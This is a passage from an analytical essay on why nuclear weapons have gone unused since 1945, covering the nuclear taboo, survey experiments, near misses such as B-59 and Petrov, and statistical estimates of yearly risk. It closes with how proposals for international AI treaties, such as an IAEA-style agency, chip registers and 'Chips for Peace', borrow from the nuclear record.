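Reputation appears in every row of the table, but nobody in these accounts objects that a nuclear attack would break a treaty or the laws of war. Rusk came closest when he opposed nuclear use because it would be disproportionate and would kill civilians, but he gave these as moral and political reasons.

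Officials discussed the obstacles to nuclear use at length, so their silence about the law is hard to explain as routine obedience. Dulles, who had been an international lawyer for most of his career, complained about morality and public opinion. Tannenwald counts treaties among the signs of the taboo, so she had every reason to report any legal objections she found. The United States had made a pledge like Britain's in 1978, and it covered Iraq as an NPT member, but she records nobody mentioning it in 1991.

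In the 1950s, government lawyers defended the legality of nuclear weapons. The American armed forces issued manuals stating that no existing rule made the weapons illegal in themselves. The statement suggests that somebody had questioned their legality, but it also left commanders free to plan for nuclear use.

The evidence for a norm is fairly strong by comparison, though nearly all of it is American. The Soviet Union also did not use nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, but there is no comparable record of its leaders' reasons. For Israel, Tannenwald cites the historian Avner Cohen, who finds that leaders in the wars of 1967 and 1973 felt bound by the growing international norm and their own moral code, and also had more practical concerns. The norm cannot simply be the general dislike of war that the political scientist John Mueller has proposed to explain the long peace between the great powers.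 The governments in the table were already fighting large wars and killing many people by other means.

### What the public would accept

If the taboo is strong, ordinary people should refuse to support nuclear use even when it would work better than the alternative. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). About 750 Americans read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. About 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90 per cent chance of success, but this rose to about 51 per cent when the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance.

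These figures fit a tradition better than a taboo. Four out of five people avoided nuclear weapons when doing so didn't reduce the chance of success, so they gave some weight to whether a weapon was nuclear, but many of them gave more weight to a better chance of success. Those who still objected mostly feared a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

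*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by Sagan and Valentino, gave 780 people a scenario with higher stakes. Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the advance stalls. The president can order a march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or attack the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
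|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | About 56 per cent |
| Nuclear | 2 million | About 48 per cent |
| Conventional | 100,000 | About 67 per cent |

With the same number of deaths, making the attack nuclear lowered support by about 11 percentage points. This aversion is measurable but small compared with the willingness of more than half the sample to kill 100,000 civilians. About 60 per cent said they would approve of the nuclear attack if the president had already ordered it, regardless of which death toll they had read.

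Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked similar questions in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) and found that Americans were not unusually willing to use nuclear weapons. Other researchers found more resistance when they varied what participants read or were asked. In *Still Taboo?* (2021), Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells found lower support among people who had read a vivid description of a nuclear attack's effects. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional version of the Iran experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and argued that support depended heavily on whether the questions brought law and ethics to mind. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025), Larkin and Goddard similarly conclude from this literature that stressing the legal consequences of nuclear use may lead people to think more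 about humanitarian concerns.

Larkin and Goddard also question the assumption that morality always favours restraint. Someone who believes that a small, precise nuclear weapon would kill fewer people than months of conventional fighting can support using it on moral grounds. A participant who chooses the nuclear option may therefore be putting one moral rule above another, but a survey that only counts choices will record this as the absence of a norm.

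The usual reply to the experiments is that a survey opinion differs from a leader's decision. Participants spend a few minutes on a story that gives them exact odds and death tolls. They face no objections from allies and will not have to live with the result. In December 2002, six in ten Americans polled said a nuclear response would be acceptable if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons on American troops. Twelve years earlier, when the danger was real, President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack.

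Evidence about people closer to power supports the reply. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied the records of 26 war games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. Their reasons included damage to the country's reputation and doubt about what the weapons would achieve. A game is still not a war, but the players were the kind of people who would have advised the president.

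However, the reply weakens part of Tannenwald's account, because she names domestic opinion as one way the taboo restrains leaders. If a president could expect most voters to support a nuclear strike once he had ordered it, fear of the public would give him little reason to hold back, and the restraint would have to come from allies, advisers or his own conscience. Public opposition to nuclear use may have been stronger in the past. Tannenwald cites polls from the mid-1950s onwards in which majorities of Americans supported a policy of no first use. But these polls asked a general question about policy, and respondents did not have to choose between a nuclear strike and the deaths of 20,000 soldiers.

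### Whether treaties made nuclear weapons a class apart

Law could have mattered even if no official ever cited it, by shaping how people classify weapons. The norm depends on people grouping small nuclear weapons with the largest ones rather than with ordinary bombs, and nothing in the physics requires that grouping. International institutions began early to distinguish nuclear weapons from ordinary ones. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons, and in August 1948 a UN commission included them in its definition of "weapons of mass destruction".

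The distinction between nuclear and other weapons might not have lasted. In October 1953 the Eisenhower administration decided to treat nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions, and Dulles spent the next five years trying unsuccessfully to persuade the public and America's allies to see them as ordinary. Several treaties then strengthened the distinction. The 1963 test ban restricted nuclear explosions of every size, and Tannenwald observes that no government had ever accepted a ban on testing a weapon before. The nuclear-weapon-free zones kept all nuclear weapons out of entire regions, and through them the United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use. Tannenwald argues that each agreement created another place where a government would have to defend a nuclear attack, which made an attack harder to justify.

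The clearest example concerns nuclear explosions that had no military purpose. In the 1960s the American Atomic Energy Commission wanted to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. The test ban obstructed this by forbidding explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. During the NPT negotiations the government's arms control agency insisted on treating all nuclear explosives alike, and the treaty bars most members from acquiring any of them. The United States abandoned its programme in the 1970s, partly because of cost and environmental damage. Schelling thought the decisive argument was that peaceful explosions would accustom the world to nuclear explosions in general. Law plausibly protected the norm by preventing explosions that would have weakened it. The protection was incomplete, because the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred such explosions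 underground while it belonged to both treaties.

The 2017 prohibition treaty stigmatises all nuclear weapons more directly, but it came too late to explain most of the period without nuclear war, and no known decision about nuclear use has depended on it.

The rival view is that the norm came first and the law recorded it, and the dates support this. Eisenhower was complaining about a taboo ten years before the test ban. In 1958 he told his advisers that world opinion was more powerful than the new hydrogen bombs in forcing the United States to follow certain policies. By then fear of radioactive fallout had given rise to a large protest movement, which helped bring about a pause in testing and then the treaty. McNamara and Rusk already objected to nuclear use when they began negotiating limits. The norm could also work where no law applied. No treaty forbade the United States to build the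 neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, but President Jimmy Carter put off its production in 1978 after protesters argued that it would make nuclear war easier to start.

Chemical weapons give a further reason to doubt that legal prohibition is the decisive factor. A 1925 protocol forbade their use in war, and a treaty in force since 1997 bans them altogether. Yet Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s and Syria used them in its civil war, while nuclear weapons, which no comparable ban covers, have not been used in war since 1945. The comparison is loose because chemical weapons are easier to make and far less destructive, but it does show that a complete ban is neither necessary for restraint nor enough to guarantee it.

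Older law may still have helped the norm to begin. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the atomic bomb project hoped that the public would come to reject the bomb as it had rejected poison gas. After Hiroshima, American officials played down reports of radiation sickness, apparently because they feared the bomb would be compared to gas. Gas already carried a stigma, and decades of treaties against it had probably contributed to that stigma. If so, law supplied part of the model for the nuclear norm even though it had no rule on nuclear weapons.

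On balance, the evidence suggests that law helped to maintain the norm from 1963 onwards, mainly by keeping all nuclear explosions in one category, but did not create it. How much it helped is unknown, and the cases after 1963 give little reason to think it helped much, since Nixon gave way to protesters and Bush had an army that didn't need nuclear weapons.

Better evidence could change this judgement. The most useful would be records of decisions after 1963 in which an official argued that the treaties had made nuclear use harder to defend, even if nobody thought it illegal. Russian, Israeli, Indian or Pakistani records would help more than further American ones, because little is known about how those governments reason. Experiments could separate the effect of law from that of morality by telling one group of participants that a strike would break a treaty, another that most people think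 it immoral, and a third both. If the treaty made no difference once people knew the moral objection, the case for an indirect effect would be weaker. If a major power resumes nuclear tests, researchers could ask the same questions before and after, to see whether people who have grown used to nuclear explosions become more willing to accept them in war.

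## How far chance explains the record

Deterrence, the norm and the law all explain non-use by what restrained leaders. But a false alarm, a misread signal or an officer acting alone could also have led to a nuclear explosion that no leader wanted. If some of these incidents ended safely by chance, restraints on leaders do not explain those outcomes.

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, calls an outcome nuclear luck if control by leaders and institutions does not account for it. Luck in this sense depends on what caused the outcome, not on how likely it was. A driver who falls asleep on an empty road and wakes unhurt has been lucky, even if most drivers who did the same would also have survived. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he points out that political and military leaders have long acknowledged luck, while scholars have left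 it out of their explanations.

### Three near misses

In October 1962 the United States imposed a naval blockade on Cuba because the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there. Neither leader seems to have wanted a nuclear war. The historian Sergey Radchenko finds no sign that Khrushchev intended to order a nuclear strike from the island (*The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Engelsberg Ideas). On 22 October the Kremlin apparently forbade its troops there to use any of their nuclear weapons, but the danger was greater further down the chain of command.

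On or around 27 October, American warships found B-59, a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine, near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The US government had told the Soviet government that it would use such charges, but nobody had told the submarine crews. B-59 had been out of contact for two days, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did not know whether a war had begun. According to Vadim Orlov, who was on board, Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. He ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced.

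Historians dispute much of this. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, give two versions. In one, Arkhipov vetoed a launch that two other officers wanted. In the other, from the submarine's communications officer, Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but the crew never came close to firing on purpose. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London research institute Chatham House, write that the officers could fire without an order from Moscow if three of them agreed, but other sources contradict this.

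Radchenko thinks the dramatic version rests on contradictory oral history, and he agrees with a fellow historian that the chance of nuclear war was "exceedingly small". An order to prepare a torpedo is weak evidence of an intention to fire it. The captain of B-130, another submarine in the squadron, gave the same order mainly because he feared that his political officer would report him for hesitating. But Radchenko is judging the chance of nuclear war, and a single nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer would have ended the record of non-use even if neither government had retaliated.

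On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and the United States sent two fighters from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which a pilot could physically fire without anyone's permission. Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy that his forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

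The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had more ordinary causes. On 9 November 1979, a technician loaded a training tape into a live system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and its computers showed a major Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews prepared to take off. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found no sign of missiles, and ended the alarm after six minutes.

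On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. Lewis and colleagues report that General William Odom telephoned President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 2.26 in the morning to tell him that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from informing the president when Odom rang a third time and said no other system had detected anything.

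Sources disagree about how far such alarms got. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe three stages in the American procedure. When a sensor indicates a launch, officers hold a missile display conference to examine the data. If a different type of sensor seems to confirm it, they hold a threat assessment conference. They call a missile attack conference, which briefs the president, only if they have high confidence in the warning. The 1979 alarm led to a threat assessment conference, and Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that led to a missile attack conference. The Brzezinski story, which rests on later recollection, is hard to reconcile with this, because in it an alarm came within a minute of reaching the president without a missile attack conference.

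Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched missiles. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was covering a supervisor's shift at the control centre, had instructions to pass on any warning immediately, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He decided that the warning was false because five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike and the system could not detect their trails. It later turned out that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

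Accounts of what Petrov did also differ. Lewis and colleagues write that he reported a false alarm to his superiors, while Baum and colleagues write that he declined to report it and mention only one missile. It is unclear how much depended on him, since Lewis and colleagues accept that somebody higher up might have reached the same conclusion. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet general who had worked on nuclear command, said that false alarms were frequent because the equipment was unreliable, which would have given other officers good reason to doubt this one.

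Barrett and colleagues place only one alarm at the final stage, and it came after the Cold War. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated the case used to authorise a launch. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. Notice of the practice depth charges in 1962 had also failed to reach the people who needed it. Agreements to give notice are among the easier arms control measures to negotiate, but they can prevent a false alarm only if the notice reaches the crews on duty.

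### How researchers chose the incidents

Lewis and colleagues describe thirteen near misses, from October 1962 to the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001 and 2002. They chose cases in which somebody considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They therefore left out weapons accidents, such as the 1961 crash in which an American bomber dropped two hydrogen bombs near Goldsboro, North Carolina. They also left out that year's Berlin crisis, because they thought the two sides had escalated by hedging against each other rather than by mistake. They warn that there may be many more cases, since governments keep such incidents secret. Britain and the United States may look especially accident-prone only because they publish more than other nuclear-armed states.

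Baum and colleagues, who work with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, collected sixty incidents from earlier surveys. They listed fourteen ways a nuclear war could start and found incidents that matched all but two. The incidents include much more than near misses. Among them are the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Falklands War, a mistaken missile warning that a state agency texted to people in Hawaii in 2018, and an attempt by Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist.

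Baum and colleagues did not rate how close each incident came to nuclear war, because experts disagree too much. Lewis and colleagues think several came very close, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais concluded that no incident since 1945 did. A 2022 Chatham House paper also acknowledges much debate about what counts as a near miss. Dividing the sixty incidents by the number of years would therefore produce a rate with no clear meaning. James Scouras, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, considers the study of close calls a necessary but incomplete and uncertain guide to the future.

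### Safeguards or luck

People who trust the safeguards can see the same incidents as successes. In 1979 officers followed a procedure for checking a computer against other sensors and had the right answer within minutes. The political scientist Sharon Weiner (2023) describes the general belief behind this reading, that deterrence fails "safe", meaning that cooler heads prevail, the equipment works, and leaders choose not to launch. She contrasts it with Pelopidas's view that the escapes were coincidences.

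Radchenko adds that the safeguards have improved since 1962, as governments now have more secure communications, satellites that can detect preparations for an attack, and a hotline. He considers an unauthorised launch practically unthinkable today. He sees the American warnings of autumn 2022 as an example of the system working, because Washington saw what it took to be possible Russian preparations and could contact Moscow directly.

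The figures that Barrett and colleagues use give this reading some statistical support. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held 999 missile display conferences, six threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences, so the first check stopped more than 99 per cent of alarms.

The later checks have been tested far less. They stopped all six serious alarms before they reached the president, but six is a small sample. Even if 39 per cent of serious alarms reached the president, there would be a 5 per cent chance of stopping six in a row. None of the six came during a crisis like that of 1962, which would have weakened the checks. NORAD needed two signs of attack before it reported high confidence, and it counted international tension as one, so in a crisis a single faulty sensor could have supplied the other.

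By Pelopidas's definition, luck played a different part in each of the three incidents. Control explains most of the 1979 outcome, because officers had prepared for that kind of mistake. Petrov's case is mixed. His training and judgement were part of the Soviet system, but its rules required him to pass the warning on, and he was on duty only because he was covering someone else's shift. If the dramatic version of the B-59 story is true, luck was decisive. On the squadron's other three submarines, two officers could authorise a launch, but B-59 needed a third, apparently because Arkhipov, the squadron's chief of staff, happened to be aboard.

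Treating every escape as a success removes a reason to fix what went wrong. After the 1979 alarm, a State Department official wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

We cannot tell from the stories how large the risk was, so we next consider what the record alone implies. If the risk of nuclear use is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

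| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 3.6 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

Statisticians often reject a value that would make the evidence less than 5 per cent likely. By that standard, the record rules out a constant annual risk above about 3.6 per cent, the 95 per cent upper bound. The record sets no lower limit, because a risk of zero would also fit it. The same 81 years could have occurred whether nuclear use was practically impossible or slightly more likely than not.

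People who want a single figure sometimes use Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. It starts by treating every annual chance of nuclear war from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* years without a nuclear war, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). For 81 years this gives 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent.

That answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. In August 1945 the rule would have put the chance of nuclear use in the following year at 50 per cent. Starting instead from an estimate of 1 per cent, as if 98 years without nuclear use had already passed, would now give 1/181, or about 0.55 per cent. We cannot tell from the record which starting point was better.

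### Whether the record favours the law

As with the limits on arsenals, the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence about whether the NPT, in force for 56 of the years since 1945, reduced the risk. If the risk without the treaty would have been 1 per cent a year, the chance of 56 years without nuclear war would have been about 57 per cent. If the treaty halved that risk, the chance rises to about 76 per cent, which is about 1.3 times as high. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the treaty halved the risk or had no effect should therefore move from 50 to 57 per cent confidence that it halved the risk.

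Even if the treaty had removed the danger completely, the years without nuclear use would be only about 1.8 times as likely as if it had had no effect. Nuclear weapons would have to stay unused for almost 600 years before the record was twenty times as likely under a halved risk as under an unchanged one.

The evidence is this weak because nuclear use was probably unlikely in any given year, so its absence is not surprising. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a disease that strikes one person in a hundred each year. Researchers could show this by following thousands of patients, but not by following one patient for 56 years. Testing arms control law is like following one patient, because there is only one world to observe.

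The record is stronger evidence that arms control law works if the original risk of nuclear war was higher. If that risk was 3.6 per cent a year, halving it would make the 56 years without nuclear war about 2.8 times as likely, but a risk that high is hard to reconcile with the whole record. If it was 0.1 per cent a year, halving it would make those years only 1.03 times as likely.

The quiet years do not count against the law either, and they are equally weak evidence for deterrence and for the norm.

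### If the risk varies from year to year

The yearly risk has certainly not been constant. Baum and colleagues point out that tension makes some kinds of false alarm more common and leaders more likely to believe them. Suppose that all the danger since 1945 came from two crises, each with a one-in-three chance of nuclear use. The chance of getting through both is about 44 per cent, the same as the chance of getting through 81 years at a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, so we cannot tell these two histories apart from the length of the record.

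The record's implications for the law depend on when the two crises came and whether the NPT affected them. If both came before 1970, the following years would have been quiet with or without the treaty, so they are not evidence of whether it worked. If both came later and the treaty halved the risk in each, the quiet record is about 1.6 times as likely as it would be if the treaty had done nothing. In either case, the years without a crisis add no information.

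A changing risk can also make a treaty look effective when it was not. During the 1960s, missiles became harder to destroy in a surprise attack, and communications improved. If these changes made the years after 1970 safer, anyone comparing the periods before and after the treaty would wrongly credit it with the improvement. If the risk changed over time, the 3.6 per cent limit applies roughly to the average annual risk over the 81 years, and the risk in a particular year, including the present one, could be much higher.

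### Published estimates of the yearly risk

Martin Hellman, an American engineer best known for his work on cryptography, argues that even a rough estimate of the risk that deterrence fails would be useful. If that risk were 1 per cent a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war within an expected lifetime of about 85 years. If it were one in 100 million a year, people could reasonably accept it.

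Researchers have no nuclear wars since 1945 to count, so they divide the path to nuclear war into steps, some of which have happened. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Hellman that deals with crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have set off such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. He had no data on how often a crisis would lead to nuclear use, or how often that use would grow into full-scale war, so he assumed a probability of between 10 and 50 per cent for each.

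Hellman's low estimate of the risk of full-scale nuclear war is 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.02 per cent a year. The high estimate uses 0.5 in place of each 0.1 and comes to about 0.5 per cent. Without the last factor, which is the chance that nuclear use escalates to full-scale war, the risk of any nuclear use in such a crisis is about 0.2 to 1 per cent a year. Baum and colleagues object that if history had gone slightly differently, Hellman might have counted one triggering event, or five.

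Barrett and colleagues studied a different danger, an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which failures have to coincide to cause an accident. In their model, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the leader, and the leader has to decide to launch. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range of values. The median probability of such a launch was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent. Nine-tenths of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median drops to 0.3 per cent.

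The last step in the model is the least certain. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. From that one case, which did not end in a launch, the rule of succession would put the chance of a launch next time at one in three. Barrett and colleagues used a closely related method and acknowledged that its shortcomings may be most obvious at this step. The false-alarm rates they used were also about thirty years old.

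Other estimates rely more on judgement. Simon Beard, a Cambridge researcher on human extinction, reports that Carl Lundgren put the risk over the previous 66 years at more than 1 per cent a year. Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters and arrived at 1.1 per cent a year. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, the median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045 at 5 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 1 per cent.

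| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's 2008 model | Full-scale war after a crisis like that of 1962 | 0.02 to 0.5 per cent |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | Median 0.9 per cent |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war, over the previous 66 years | Above 1 per cent |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Nuclear war that could cause human extinction | About 0.05 per cent |
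| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1 per cent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | More than ten million deaths by 2045 | About 0.2 per cent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | More than ten million deaths by 2045 | About 0.05 per cent |

Beard compared the first four estimates in the table and concluded, with some confidence, that the risk of nuclear war is probably around 0.1 per cent a year and could be considerably higher. The estimates support that figure less well than he suggests because they describe different events. A war that kills ten million people is less likely than a single nuclear explosion at sea, so an estimate of 0.2 per cent for a war that deadly may not conflict with one of 1.1 per cent for "any nuclear war". The estimates are also not fully independent. Barrett and colleagues, for example, took their rate of crises from Hellman. The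 81 years without nuclear war are compatible with every figure in the table, so they don't establish which is correct.

A model of this kind can be more useful than the record for judging a possible rule, because only the model can identify how the rule would reduce the danger. Barrett and colleagues calculated what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check a warning. In the model, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and each side would need a way to confirm where the other's submarines were.

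### The survivorship problem

Another difficulty with estimates based on the past is that people can study only a past that somebody survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom describe this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). If a catastrophe would have killed everyone, no historian could find it in the record, however likely it had been.

Suppose that half of 1,000 worlds like this one have a great nuclear war. If such a war causes human extinction one time in ten, people survive in 450 of the 500 worlds that had it. The war then appears in the history of 450 of the 950 surviving worlds, or 47 per cent, which is close to the true figure of 50 per cent. If the war causes extinction nine times in ten, it appears in the history of only 50 of the 550 surviving worlds, so a danger of one in two looks like one in eleven.

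The distortion is therefore large for wars that would probably end humanity and small for limited nuclear use. If Savitsky had fired his torpedo, or Eisenhower had bombed the area around Kaesong in 1953, historians would very probably have survived to write about it, so the absence of such attacks is ordinary evidence that they were not very likely. The absence of an extinction-level war is harder to interpret, and Baum and colleagues think the true risk of a major war is higher than the historical frequency suggests.

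Critics reply that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, if 1,000 worlds each face a 10 per cent risk of extinction, about 900 survive, but only about 100 survive if the risk is 90 per cent. People who find themselves alive therefore have some reason to think that the risk was low. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the supposed bias does not exist.

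Defenders of the argument and their critics disagree about whether to take the existence of observers for granted. Defenders say that if nuclear war would cause extinction, any surviving historians would find no nuclear war in the record, however high the risk had been. Critics say that survival might not have happened, so it is evidence about the risk. The critics' case seems stronger, because nothing guaranteed that anyone would be here.

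For the NPT, it makes little difference whether Ćirković and colleagues or their critics are right. If the critics are right, a treaty that halved a yearly risk of 1 per cent would make the 56 years without nuclear war only about 1.3 times as likely as a treaty that did nothing. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.3, and the larger the share of the risk that came from wars nobody would have survived, the closer it is to 1.

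## What proposals for AI treaties take from the nuclear record

People who design international rules for AI often turn to nuclear history first. Most of their proposals draw on inspections, controls on nuclear material, the bargain behind the NPT, or deterrence, and each depends on a different claim about the past being true. These proposals do not depend on the eighty-one years without nuclear war, which are weak evidence that arms control law works.

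### How scholars use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists. She kept only works that were mainly about AI, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. People who see no lessons for AI in nuclear history would seldom write such a work, so the review is a better guide to how scholars use the comparison than to how many accept it.

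The works address four problems. Some ask how governments and scientists can control a new technology in its early years. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies penetrated even the secret American bomb project, and concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until the last moment, because their rivals will be close behind. Others study strategy between competing powers. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of arms races with one of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The remaining works design international institutions and agreements, or draw domestic rules from nuclear power regulation, such as requiring developers to show that certain risks are below a set level.

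Hatz's central finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful in several ways even if the two are not alike. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and examples of bold ideas that governments once took seriously. This defence is fair, but it limits what the comparison can prove. A plan's failure can serve as a warning even if no nuclear treaty ever worked, and a bold idea that governments took seriously might still have failed.

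None of the arguments Hatz describes starts from the absence of nuclear war. Some of the scholars she reviewed warn against drawing too much from the past. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that there is only one nuclear history to learn from.

### An inspection agency

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human intelligence. They proposed an international authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test systems for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how companies released them. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. A few weeks later the UN Secretary-General,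 António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

Later authors have added other tasks, such as setting standards and doing technical research. Hatz found that most of them stress the limits of the IAEA model. Many propose combining parts of the IAEA with parts of other bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN's climate panel.

The proposal assumes that inspectors can detect cheating, or deter it by making detection likely. The nuclear record partly supports this assumption, since inspectors found that North Korea had understated its plutonium but missed Iraq's secret programme. The IAEA relies on the NPT to make most states accept inspection, so an AI agency would need a similar treaty before it could inspect anyone who objected.

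### Counting chips

In AI, the nearest equivalent to plutonium and highly enriched uranium is compute, the specialised chips and computing time that developers use to train and run their systems. Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments could keep a register of chips, require data centres to report very large training runs, and deny chips to buyers who break the rules.

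Inspectors could check such reports with simple arithmetic. The computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If its owner can account for only 6 × 10²⁴, inspectors would want to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time, much as the IAEA asks about missing uranium. Sastry and colleagues accept that the comparison with uranium has limits, and Hatz notes that they mainly borrow the logic of controlling an input.

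Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing without seeing a company's or an army's secrets. New START inspectors managed something comparable when they counted warheads under covers. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how states had checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement, and concluded that verification for AI could be about as hard as problems states have already managed with nuclear weapons, but only if they prepare. They would need secure ways to check how chips are working, and an initial inspection system, even an incomplete one, that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

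In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) also urges governments to start the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. The history of the test ban supports this advice. An international group of scientists began working on how to detect underground explosions in 1976, twenty years before the CTBT opened for signature.

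The claim that rivals can verify limits on each other's weapons has better support than most others these proposals rely on. Verification worked under New START for twelve years, although that does not show that the limits prevented a war.

### Bargains modelled on the NPT

"Chips for Peace", which O'Keefe proposed in 2024, takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech calling for an international agency to promote peaceful nuclear technology. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would commit to regulating the development of the most capable AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and together restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that did not join.

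A country outside the group would have to accept the rules or try to build AI without the best chips. South Korea faced a similar choice in 1975, when it ratified the NPT under threat of losing civilian nuclear technology. The design also partly answers Downs and colleagues' objection to treaties without penalties, because members could cut off a state that broke its commitments.

The strength of that threat depends on how badly other countries need the chips. In November 2026 the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips that the United States lets them buy, because China is developing its own. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

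Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) call their proposal "NPT+". Like the NPT, it would limit how many states have the most advanced AI and share the benefits with the others. Its main addition is a set of norms, absent from the NPT, on how those states may use the AI. Supporters of NPT+ can therefore cite the slow spread of nuclear weapons as evidence for the parts modeled on the NPT. The nuclear record provides much weaker evidence that rules would restrain use, because the norm against using nuclear weapons developed before the treaties that strengthened it.

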